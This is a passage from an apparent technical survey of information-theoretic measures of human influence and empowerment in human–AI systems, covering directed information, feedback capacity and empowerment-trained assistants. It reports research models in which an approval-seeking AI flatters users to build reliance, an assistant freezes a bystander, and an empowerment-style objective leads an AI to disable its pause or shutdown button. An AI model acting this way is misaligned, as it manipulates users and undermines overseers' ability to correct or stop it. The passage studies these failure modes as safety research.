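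A one-step calculation can also make the human's influence look too small. Suppose the AI on the staircase tosses a coin once, sets its switch accordingly and never touches it again. In a single round, a human who doesn't know the result has zero bits of influence over the light. But if she sets her own switch at random for ten rounds, the ten states of the light carry 9 bits about her choices, because only the AI's one coin toss is unknown. She can also work out the position of the AI's switch from the first round and set the light as she likes from then on.

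### Directed information

In 1990 James Massey proposed a measure that follows the order of events. Write Aⁿ for the human's first n actions and Rⁿ for the first n outcomes. The directed information from her actions to the outcomes is

I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Rᵢ | Rⁱ⁻¹)

with the sum running over the rounds i = 1 to n. Each term measures how much her actions up to round i reveal about that round's outcome, beyond what the earlier outcomes had already revealed. For the driver with the disconnected wheel, every term is zero.

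Her 99 bits belong to the flow in the other direction. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, restate a conservation law that Massey published with Peter Massey in 2005:

I(Aⁿ; Rⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ) + Σ I(Rⁱ⁻¹; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹)

The last sum measures how much earlier outcomes affect her later actions. If she never reacts to outcomes, it is zero, and directed information equals ordinary mutual information. Capdepuy's thesis uses directed information to extend empowerment to agents that react to what they sense.

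Directed information can still give her credit for the AI's work. If the AI announces each turn beforehand and she moves the disconnected wheel to match, her actions come before the outcomes and predict them perfectly, at one bit per round. Permuter and Weissman (2007), in *Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel with and without Feedback*, use a version that also conditions on the other agent's actions so far:

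I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ ‖ Bⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Rᵢ | Bⁱ, Rⁱ⁻¹)

This is the repeated form of known-action influence. It again gives the driver zero, because anyone who knows the AI's turn learns nothing more from the driver's.

### The region with memory and feedback

Permuter and Weissman consider an environment with a hidden state that can change from round to round. After each round, each agent sees some fixed function of the outcome. This could be the whole outcome, a coarser version of it or nothing, so the human can see less than the AI does. Each agent picks its next action from its own past actions and what it has seen, and the two have no other way to coordinate. For a run of n rounds, the limits on the rates become

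R_A ≤ (1/n) I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ ‖ Bⁿ)

R_B ≤ (1/n) I(Bⁿ → Rⁿ ‖ Aⁿ)

R_A + R_B ≤ (1/n) I((A,B)ⁿ → Rⁿ)

As before, the region includes the rate pairs from all the policies the agents could follow. Permuter and Weissman prove that it converges to the exact capacity region as n grows, provided that the state changes independently of the agents' actions and in a statistically steady way. Weather on a road meets this condition, but the car's speed doesn't, because the driver and the AI both change it. When actions affect the state, as they do in most tasks that a person and a machine share, the paper gives only an inner and an outer bound, which may not coincide.

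The formulas show that feedback can't enlarge the region for some channels, including the switch. If a fault also flips the light one time in ten, the two rates can add up to at most 0.53 bits, whether or not the agents watch the light. Feedback doesn't enlarge the region when faults come in bursts either, although the limit then depends on how predictable the bursts are. If two agents can't convey anything through a memoryless channel without feedback, adding feedback doesn't change that.

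These conclusions can be proved without evaluating the formulas. Gerhard Kramer had earlier found a directed-information formula for channels without memory. Tandon and Ulukus (2008), in *Outer Bounds for Multiple Access Channels with Feedback using Dependence Balance*, describe it as impossible to compute because the sequences it involves grow without limit.

### Resending after a mismatch

The agreement channel with two options is an exception, since the exact benefit of feedback is known. After a mismatch, an observer can't tell who picked which option, but each agent can work it out from its own choice. Both agents then know something the observer doesn't, and they can work together to convey it.

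In 1975 Thomas Gaarder and Jack Wolf used this channel to show that feedback can enlarge a capacity region. Their scheme has two stages:

1. Both agents choose freely for N rounds, sending one bit each per round. They disagree in about half of the rounds, which leaves the observer short of N/2 bits.
2. Both agents now know all the missing bits. They coordinate their choices to make all three outcomes equally likely, which conveys log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per round, so they need about 0.315N more rounds.

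Each agent has sent N bits in about 1.315N rounds, a rate of 0.760 bits per round. The best equal rate without feedback is 0.75. The gain comes entirely from coordinating in the second stage. If the agents instead divided the missing bits between them and sent their shares independently, at a combined 1.5 bits per round, the second stage would take N/3 rounds and each agent's rate would be exactly 0.75.

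Thomas Cover and Cyril Leung improved on the two stages in 1981 by overlapping them, so that the agents resend old information while sending new. Their rates satisfy

R_A ≤ I(A;R|B,U)

R_B ≤ I(B;R|A,U)

R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R)

where the agents' actions are independent given U. According to *Perfect vs. Independent Feedback in the Multiple-Access Channel* (2023), U represents what both agents know from the feedback. It plays the role that a private conversation played in Willems's conferencing model, except that nobody needs a separate link.

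Willems proved in 1982 that no scheme does better when either agent's action can be deduced from the other's action and the outcome. The two-option agreement channel meets this condition. Its best equal rate is 0.791 bits, a result from Willems's later work reported in *On capacities of the two-user union channel with complete feedback* (Jiang, Polyanskii and Vorobyev, 2018). To reach this rate, the agents follow a shared pattern that encodes what the observer missed in the previous block of rounds. Each agent departs from the pattern about 24 per cent of the time to send something new, so their choices match in about 64 per cent of the rounds.

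| Arrangement on the agreement channel, n = 2 | Each agent's rate, in bits |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.75 |
| Gaarder and Wolf's two stages | 0.760 |
| Best practical code in Jiang and colleagues that never errs | 0.773 |
| Best possible with feedback | 0.791 |
| Half of the joint capacity | 0.792 |

Feedback therefore recovers about 97 per cent of what the agents could gain from perfect coordination. They can't get the rest because they would have to match in two thirds of the rounds, and agents who stay that close to a shared pattern together have only 1.49 bits of new information to send. The error-free feedback code still gives each agent more than any code without feedback could, even one that allowed a small risk of error.

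The human doesn't have to watch the outcomes herself. *A New Achievable Rate Region for the Discrete Memoryless Multiple-Access Channel* (2009) credits Willems with showing that the Cover–Leung rates remain achievable when only one sender receives feedback. The AI could therefore watch the outcomes, infer what she did and help resend it, while she would only need to remember her own choices. She would still need software to encode her decisions.

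Feedback can't create unlimited coordination. Tandon and Ulukus build on a bound that Andries Hekstra and Willems called dependence balance:

I(A;B|T) ≤ I(A;B|R,T)

Here T summarizes the past. The correlation the agents use in a round can't exceed the correlation that remains once the outcome is known. Synergy is the second quantity minus the first, so agents who coordinate only through feedback can't have negative synergy, given T. With the two lamps, this rules out an AI that copies each of the human's random choices at the moment she makes it.

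Even a little noise makes the problem much harder. Tandon and Ulukus write the two-option agreement channel as a sum of two binary actions and add a fair coin flip to it. The best equal rate with feedback is known only to lie between 0.439 and 0.453 bits. Agents who choose at random without feedback get 0.41 bits.

On the steering rack, by contrast, the answer is exact. Lawrence Ozarow solved the case of two Gaussian senders with feedback in 1984. When the driver and the motor each have a power of 3 and their pushes have correlation ρ, the total can't exceed either of these limits:

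½ log₂(7 + 6ρ)

log₂(4 − 3ρ²)

More correlation raises the first limit, because pushes in the same direction move the wheels further, and lowers the second, because the agents have less new information to send. The limits meet at ρ ≈ 0.52 and a total of 1.67 bits, compared with 1.40 bits without feedback and 1.85 bits if the agents always push together. Feedback therefore adds 19 per cent to the total, less than the doubling that Thomas's 1987 theorem allows for Gaussian channels like this one.

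### Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment

In the feedback schemes, each agent's actions depend on what the other has done. Abel and colleagues measure this dependence as plasticity, which they define as the directed information from an agent's observations to its later actions. They extend Massey's definition of directed information to cover any two intervals of time, so an analyst can measure how much last week's observations shape today's actions.

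Plasticity has the same formula as empowerment, with the two parties swapped. If a human and an AI interact only by observing each other's actions, the plasticity of each is the other's influence on it. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players. A player with more chips can make more kinds of bet, which gives that player more influence and the opponent more to react to.

They also prove that an agent can't have the most influence and the most plasticity at once. Suppose the human and the AI exchange messages for n rounds, one message each per round. If the human has |A| possible messages and the AI has |B|, then

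I(Aⁿ → Bⁿ) + Σ I(Bⁱ⁻¹; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹) ≤ n · min(log₂|A|, log₂|B|)

This follows from the conservation law, because the left side is the mutual information between the two sequences of messages. In 100 rounds of yes-or-no messages, the human's influence on the AI and the AI's influence on her can add up to at most 100 bits. The theorem as printed counts b − a steps in an interval from a to b inclusive, which is one too few, so it would allow no influence in a single round.

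The bound forces a trade-off only between agents who have reached it, so it doesn't prove that influence between people and AI systems is zero-sum. Two agents who ignore each other have zero bits of influence, and if each starts to react to the other, both gain. The bound also applies to one fixed pair of policies over the same stretches of time, so it doesn't limit what each agent could do with another policy. Abel and colleagues note that an agent can alternate between periods of high influence and periods of high plasticity. Finally, the bound concerns how the agents influence each other, whereas a capacity region concerns how they influence a shared outcome.

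The measure can miss an operator's reliance on advice. Abel and colleagues show that an agent has zero plasticity in any environment whose responses are fully determined by what came before. So if an AI recommends "approve" every time and an operator always approves, the AI's measured influence on her is zero bits, even if she relies on it completely. Only a test that changed the recommendation would reveal her reliance.

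### When the AI acts through the human

An AI that only gives advice has no actuator. Suppose the human alone can switch a lamp on or off, and B is the AI's recommendation. In the table p(r|a,b), B makes no difference to the lamp, so the capacity region gives the human 1 bit and the AI none. The region assumes that the two choose independently given whatever signal they share, but the purpose of advice is to make A depend on B. To find the AI's influence, we have to treat the human as part of its channel:

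p(r|b) = Σ p(a|b) p(r|a)

Suppose the AI recommends "on" or "off" at random. The human follows the recommendation some of the time. Otherwise, she decides for herself, choosing each setting equally often.

| How often she follows the advice | AI's influence on the lamp, in bits | What she adds beyond the advice, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 |
| Half the time | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.71 | 0.29 |
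| Always | 1 | 0 |

The lamp holds one bit, so whatever the AI's advice contributes no longer comes from her. Despite this, her unknown-action influence is 1 bit in every row, because she operates the lamp throughout and could stop following the advice at any time.

People often rely on this freedom to argue that a system that only talks is safe. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, tests the argument in a model where reliance grows with use. He gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that they are usually right, stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. Let ε be the share of decisions in which the human does what the advice directs. After each message m,

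new ε = (1 − δ)·ε + η(m)·(1 − ε)

where η(m) is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman measures the human's power by how much of what she wants she can still guarantee, whatever the AI says. If the AI can recommend anything she might have done anyway, a higher ε never increases this guarantee and usually lowers it. In his simplest example, she wants the same action in every round and can guarantee it only in a share 1 − ε of them. When she follows the advice half the time, she has lost half of her guarantee, although the lamp example puts the AI's influence at that level of reliance at only 0.19 bits.

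The AI in the model seeks approval and has no interest in power as such. In each round it either gives its most helpful answer or sends a flattering, slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The second option costs c in approval now. But a user who relies on the AI rates it more highly, by α for each unit of ε, so the investment pays if the AI values future approval enough. When reliance doesn't fade and there is no limit on the number of rounds, building it pays if

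γ > c / (αη + c)

where γ is the weight that the AI gives to each round relative to the one before.

Oberman's numerical example (c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95) varies the length of the session while keeping the AI's objective the same. In a 16-round session, building reliance in the first round raises approval by 0.01 in each of the 15 rounds that follow. After discounting, the total gain is 0.102, slightly more than the loss of 0.1 from building reliance. In a 15-round session, only 14 rounds follow, so the gain is 0.097 and the best policy is to answer helpfully throughout. If the session never ends, the formulas imply that the AI builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the human follows it about 47 per cent of the time, and then stops.

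The usual safeguards limit different parts of the harm:

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One check of ε before deployment | The starting level of reliance | Any later growth |
| A fixed cap on ε | How much of her guarantee she can lose | Harm already done to the state of the world |
| Resetting reliance after short sessions | The AI's incentive to build reliance | Reliance that she brings to each session, and past harm |

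Even a low cap on how often a person follows an AI's advice can leave a large risk over many rounds. Oberman describes a world with a good state and an irreversible bad state. If the AI keeps directing the person towards the bad state and she follows it in only 1 per cent of rounds, the chance that she is still in the good state after 100 rounds is 37 per cent.

The model contains no data about real users, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval. If α is zero, the AI has no reason to build reliance. In the simplest example, both the helpful answer and the flattering message direct the human away from what she wants, so the harm from following them is built into the example. The model also assumes that she either obeys or ignores each message, whereas a real person might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman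 lists this as a limitation, along with using a single number for reliance and assuming that her goals don't change. The model does establish that a test of one exchange can't show whether a long relationship is safe. An AI that always recommends what she would have chosen anyway does her no harm, but if it ever stops doing so, she can guarantee herself less than before.

### Unequal speed

In all of these models, the agents share a clock and each takes one action per round. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people produce only about 10 bits per second across a wide range of tasks. A fast typist, for example, enters 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of ordinary English carries roughly one bit. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that such figures leave out the fast, largely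 unconscious control of the body. The right figure for a shared channel depends on the outcome, so 10 bits per second may be reasonable for written instructions but too low for steering a car.

When the human acts more slowly than the AI, an analyst can make each round as short as one AI action and keep the human's action the same for many rounds. For example, if the human holds one push on the lever for 100 rounds, an observer can read it reliably even when the AI pushes at random. On the switch, repeating the same action doesn't help if the AI plays at random in every round.

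A slow human can keep all her influence while a much faster AI acts on the same outcome. Suppose the outcome can carry 1,000 bits per second, divided in any way between the two agents, and she can supply 10. The AI can send 990 bits per second without reducing her rate. If it takes the last 10 as well, it raises its own rate by only 1 per cent but reduces hers to zero.

Speed also changes who moves first. An AI that reacts within a fraction of a second can see the human's push before the outcome is settled. On the lever, this lets it give her the full bit or none. The human can't do the same, because by the time she has seen one of the AI's actions, it may have taken hundreds more.

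Ten bits are just enough for a supervisor to pick out one action in a thousand, so if a machine takes a thousand actions a second, she could in principle veto any one of them each second. But she would first have to find the action that deserved a veto, and the estimate of her output doesn't include the time she needs to read. Delaying irreversible actions would give her some of that time, if there are few enough for her to check.

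## Whether more bits mean more control: goals and trained assistants

In the lever example, an AI that always pushes left leaves the human more bits than one that pushes at random. But if she wants each position equally often, she gets the one she wants three times in four with either AI, so the extra bits don't help her.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) examine how much control measured in bits can differ from the ability to achieve goals. They report that Claude, an AI model, carried out the derivations and drafted the text, and they take responsibility for both. The main counterexamples are simple enough to check by hand.

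### Three measures of a human's power

In the paper's model, a human and an AI act on the same environment for n steps, and both see its full state. The human pursues one of M possible goals. The AI has no access to that goal, so its policy can't depend on it.

Her empowerment is still her capacity under the AI's policy, but she may now react to what she sees. It is the largest directed information I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ) that any rule for choosing her actions can produce over the n steps.

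Goal revelation is how much an observer can learn about her goal, G, from the sequence of states, Rⁿ. If all M goals are equally likely beforehand, goal revelation is I(G;Rⁿ), which is at most log₂ M bits. It can be much lower if different goals lead to the same behaviour. For example, if a supervisor with a hundred possible goals always ends up either approving or rejecting, her behaviour reveals at most 1 bit about her goal.

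The third quantity, her power to attain goals, is about success. Let C(g) be the chance that she would attain goal g within the n steps if she pursued it. Her power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is a number no smaller than 1. If she can attain k goals for certain and no others, her power is log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham (2026) proposed this measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

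Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors prove a chain of bounds that links the three:

floor ≤ I(G;Rⁿ) ≤ I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ) ≤ empowerment

The floor rises with her power to attain goals. When ζ is 1 and c is the average of C(g) over all the goals, it is

floor = log₂ M − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(M − 1)

or zero if c is below 1/M. Each inequality has its own reason:

1. An observer can guess her goal by checking which goal the sequence of states satisfied. If no sequence satisfies two goals, this guess is right at least a share c of the time. Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain an observer can remain about something they guess correctly that often, then gives the floor.
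2. Her goal affects the states only through her actions, so the states can't reveal more about her goal than the information that flows from her actions.
3. Her actual behaviour is one of the rules over which empowerment takes the maximum.

On the lever, with left and right as the two goals, the chain gives these values in bits:

| AI's policy | Success if she wants left | Success if she wants right | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
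|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies her push | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always pushes left | 100% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Pushes at random | 75% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

### A useless board and swapped controls

High attainment guarantees high revelation, and high revelation guarantees high empowerment. Neither converse holds, and the paper gives a counterexample to each.

Suppose the human stands in a hall with four rooms, and her goal is to enter one of them. The hall also has a board of seven toggles that don't affect any of her goals. The AI decides whether the doors or the toggles respond to her. She has three steps.

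If the toggles respond, at each step she can flip one of the seven or wait. That makes 8³ = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits, but every door stays shut. If the doors respond, she can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or enter none. That makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits, but she can reach every goal.

| What responds to her | Empowerment, in bits | Goal revelation, in bits | Success at any goal |
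|---|---|---|---|
| Seven toggles | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Four doors | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

An AI that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the toggles. Even two toggles would be enough to mislead it, because flipping either one or waiting gives 3³ = 27 sequences over three steps. More time makes the error worse, since a fourth step adds 3 bits to the board of seven but raises the number of sequences with the doors only from 13 to 17.

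The board is artificial, but the problem is common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. In any detailed environment, most of the states a person could bring about differ in ways that don't matter to her.

The other example concerns goal revelation. A human has two possible goals and a control for each. Each control delivers its goal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer therefore learns her goal in 90 per cent of cases, which gives 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wiring, she gets the wrong goal 90 per cent of the time and never the right one, but an observer who knows about the swap can work out what she wanted as often as before. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, while her success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero and the floor falls from 0.53 bits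 to zero.

This result assumes that she keeps using the controls as before. If she noticed the swap, she could use each control for the other goal and return to 90 per cent. Empowerment measures what someone who understood the controls could do with them. Attainment depends on what she would actually do, so an AI needs an accurate model of her behaviour to calculate it.

In an earlier paper that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss, Reddy, Levine and Dragan noticed the same problem with a keyboard. Shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state. Reddy and his co-authors added a second reward for commands that depend consistently on the situation, because they assumed that people press keys more erratically when an interface makes no sense to them.

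Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures on 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated human had eight actions with five possible outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and she always took the action most likely to attain the one she wanted. Across states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and revelation and the floor were highest in the same state in 41.8 per cent. The paper compares this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, because two unrelated measures would share the same top state out of 50 only 2 per cent of the time. The state with the highest revelation also ranked, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. In these environments, bits were a fairly good guide to which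 states let her reach her goals. But the simulation contains no useless toggles or swapped controls, and the measures agreed less as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

### What a larger region can hide

Capacity regions inherit both problems. Suppose that in the hall with the rooms and toggles, the AI also has a lamp that it can switch on or off at each step. Over three steps it can send 3 bits through the lamp without affecting the human. If R records everything, the two possible designs have these regions:

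| What responds to the human | Her best rate over three steps | AI's best rate over three steps | Shape of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors | 3.70 | 3 | Rectangle |
| Seven toggles | 9 | 3 | Rectangle |

The region for the toggles contains the region for the doors, so every pair of rates the doors allow is also possible with the toggles. Neither region has a forced trade-off. The human's guaranteed share is also higher with the toggles, because the AI's lamp can't interfere with them. The toggle design is better by all these figures, even though she can't enter any room in it.

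An analyst can correct this by leaving the toggles out of the outcome. If R records only which room, if any, she ends up in, she has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits with the doors and none with the toggles. The analyst has to know which parts of the outcome matter to her, but not which room she wants.

The three rate limits don't reveal swapped controls, whichever outcome the analyst chooses. They depend on the probabilities in p(r|a,b), not on what the actions are called. If the effects of two of the human's actions are swapped, she can swap how often she uses them, and all three limits stay the same. A car with normal steering and one with reversed steering therefore have the same region, but a driver who doesn't know about the reversal would crash the second one. To find such faults, the analyst has to watch people try to reach their goals.

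Bits are more reliable as evidence of what a human can't do. Since the floor can't exceed her empowerment, someone who is to attain each of four goals nine times in ten needs at least

2 − h(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂ 3 = 1.37 bits

The driver who keeps only 0.008 bits per step against a much stronger steering motor would need more than 160 steps to reach that standard, however well she steered. A low figure can therefore rule out useful control, though a high one doesn't guarantee it.

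For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower limit on goal revelation that an analyst can estimate from logs. It needs the share s of sessions in which users attained the goal they were pursuing, and the share q that would satisfy a randomly chosen goal by accident:

I(G;Rⁿ) ≥ s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))

For example, if there are four goals, each session satisfies one of them on average and users succeed 80 per cent of the time, then q is 0.25 and the limit is 0.96 bits. If users never succeeded but each session still satisfied one of the other goals, the limit would be 0.42 bits, because consistent failure also gives some information about what they wanted. An analyst should therefore report the success rate, s, alongside the limit. The logs must also record which goal each user was pursuing, which may be hard to establish. The paper recommends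 the limit only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for a high value would make that value less trustworthy.

### An assistant trained on empowerment

Despite these problems, empowerment has a large practical advantage as an objective for an AI, because the AI doesn't have to know what the human wants. People's goals change and are hard to infer from their behaviour, so an assistant that tries to guess them may pursue the wrong ones.

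Training an assistant to win approval avoids the need to specify goals, but may reduce people's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Oberman's model of advice assumed such a link. The study doesn't show that reliance grows with use, but recommends looking at repeated sessions to capture effects that build up.

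In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant on empowerment. They started from the common complaint that programmers accept a large block of suggested code and then have to find and fix the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. They wanted an assistant that writes the routine code and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

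Computing the capacity from a programmer's keystrokes to her finished program would be hopeless, so they used predictability as a stand-in. If a language model can easily predict what she will type next, her typing carries little information about how the program will turn out. The assistant should write that part for her. Their method, Empower, works as follows:

1. Take a program that a person has already written and pick a random point in it.
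2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of the text that follows, one piece at a time.
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, each given the text before it. The product of these probabilities is 0.68 after three pieces and 0.21 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method doesn't need user ratings or a record of what users were trying to build.

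In a simulation where another language model played the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192 per cent over an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. Ellis and colleagues then tested Empower with 18 people, who preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent less of the code they had accepted.

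These results show that an objective without goals can produce an assistant that people find useful. They are weaker evidence for the theory behind that objective, because Empower can also be described as a rule for stopping when the next piece of text is uncertain, and that rule makes sense for reasons unrelated to channel capacity. The method saves the programmer effort, so more of what she types reflects a decision, but it doesn't enlarge the set of programs she could write, since she could have typed the routine parts herself.

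The problem of the useless toggles could arise here too. Empower would tend to stop at the name of a variable, which is often hard to predict but rarely matters. It would also tend to continue past a default setting that most programmers choose, even though that setting may be wrong for the programmer it is helping. Ellis and colleagues believe that theirs is the first language-model agent trained on this principle, and it is unclear whether anyone has since trained another.

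### A user, a bystander and an assistant

An assistant that increases one person's influence can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests this in simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. An assistant learns by trial and error either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help reach it. Neither objective accounts for the bystander.

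The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment over the whole episode than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, if it maximises the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, if it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
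| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only for the two most capable assistants. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the objective based on the user's goal led it to do so whenever the bystander came near the user. The researchers suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowerment calculation already assumes other people move at random, so freezing them brings less benefit.

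Some assistants did harm without acting against the bystander. In one layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never had a goal in that corner. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

The definition of disempowerment counts any loss, however small, so if an assistant had no real effect and the measurements differed only by chance, about half the layouts would count as disempowering. Rates of 43 to 61 per cent are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, while 96 per cent is strong evidence. The baseline is a random assistant, which will sometimes freeze the bystander when it is able to. This lowers the standard that the trained assistant has to meet and may explain part of the 27 per cent.

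The measure of empowerment also fails to account for what the trained assistant would do next. It varies a person's first move, then simulates two more steps in which everyone, including the assistant, moves at random. The result depends on where the assistant has left the boxes and the people, so an assistant that always stepped in front of the bystander at the last moment could seem harmless.

The paper also proves a condition under which the bystander must lose. Call an action of the assistant a trade-off action if, compared with the baseline, it raises the user's long-term empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the baseline does, with later steps counting for less. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from all other differences between the two assistants. The bystander ends up with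 less empowerment if

η · δ > ε

For example, if an assistant takes five extra trade-off actions, the bystander might lose 0.2 bits from each, for a total of 1 bit. The bystander is then worse off unless the assistant's other actions give back at least 1 bit. The theorem only adds up these gains and losses, and doesn't predict how often an assistant will find such actions worthwhile. But it does explain why the same layout can be harmless under one objective and harmful under another.

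We can read this as a channel with the user, the bystander and the assistant as its three senders. The capacity region for three senders has seven conditions, instead of the three for two senders, with one for each group of senders whose messages an observer might decode wrongly. But in these experiments the assistant has no message of its own to send. For each fixed assistant action b, the user and the bystander share an ordinary two-sender channel, and the assistant's choice of b determines which one.

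Suppose a box blocks one of the user's three possible moves, and the assistant can push it into the bystander's doorway:

| Where the box is | User's bits | Bystander's bits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's way | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| In the bystander's doorway | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| In an empty corner | 1.58 | 1 | 2.58 |

An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment will move the box out of the user's way. If it can move the box only to the doorway, the user gains 0.58 bits and the bystander loses 1, so their total falls. An analysis with only two senders, the user and the assistant, would leave out the bystander's loss. If the assistant can also move the box to the corner, it has no reason to prefer the corner to the doorway. A rule that breaks such ties in the bystander's favour would not reduce the user's empowerment.

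The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts in which an assistant devoted to the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and didn't change significantly in the others. But the user reached fewer goals. Adding up empowerment also requires someone to decide how much each person's bits should count, and requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do.

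### Rewarding goals instead of bits

Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that measures success directly without requiring the AI to know what anyone currently wants. The AI considers a wide range of goals a person might have. For each goal g, it uses a model of human behaviour to estimate her chance of attaining it, C(g), giving less weight to goals that take longer. It then combines these values into a measure of her power, log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

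The paper requires ζ to be above 1, so that reliable success at one goal counts for more than unreliable success at several, and suggests a value of 2. In the lever example, two AIs that give the human the same average success then give her different amounts of power. The AI that always pushes left gives her log₂(1² + 0.5²) = 0.32 bits, while the random one gives her log₂(0.75² + 0.75²) = 0.17 bits.

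The objective then combines the power of everyone affected in a way that favours those who have least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·power)

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to the weakest. In the example with the box, suppose that each person's possible goals are the places she can reach. Power then equals the number of bits in the table. With ξ = 1, P is 0 when both people have 1 bit and −0.42 when the user has 1.58 and the bystander none. Even if the user gained a hundred bits, P would still be below 0. An assistant that simply added up bits would accept that exchange.

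Heitzig and Potham work out what an AI with this objective would do in several simple situations. An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer a person as many options as possible, but their objective accounts for people choosing less accurately from long menus. In their model, a person picks the option she wants out of k with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a larger β means a more careful person. With ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, which is 19 when β is 3.

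The AI would also ask for confirmation before acting on an instruction. If people make a mistake one time in ten and a short delay does little harm, asking once is best. An AI that maximised capacity would have no reason to ask, because it doesn't account for human mistakes.

The objective has a more troubling consequence when a person can switch the AI off. Being able to pause the AI adds to her power, but she loses its help while it is paused. In one example, the AI raises her power from 90 bits to 100. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to use it less than about one time in eleven. It disables a button that would destroy it unless it thinks she is very unlikely to press it, because she would lose its help permanently. The more useful the AI is, the stronger its reason to disable both buttons.

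Heitzig and Potham list other possible drawbacks. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to humans, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also shift power between people or from one period to another. They aren't sure that all of these are undesirable, since they would occur only where they raise human power as the objective measures it, but this defence depends on how good the measure is.

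The measure depends on the list of possible goals, so if the list divides one kind of goal into many small variations, that kind will dominate the total. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI might influence the list to make its own score look better, and they don't claim that attainment, revelation or empowerment is a safe objective by itself. The approach also relies on the AI's model of human behaviour, which can be wrong, so it loses some of the simplicity that made empowerment attractive. So far only proofs and small worked examples support it, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for ways it could fail.
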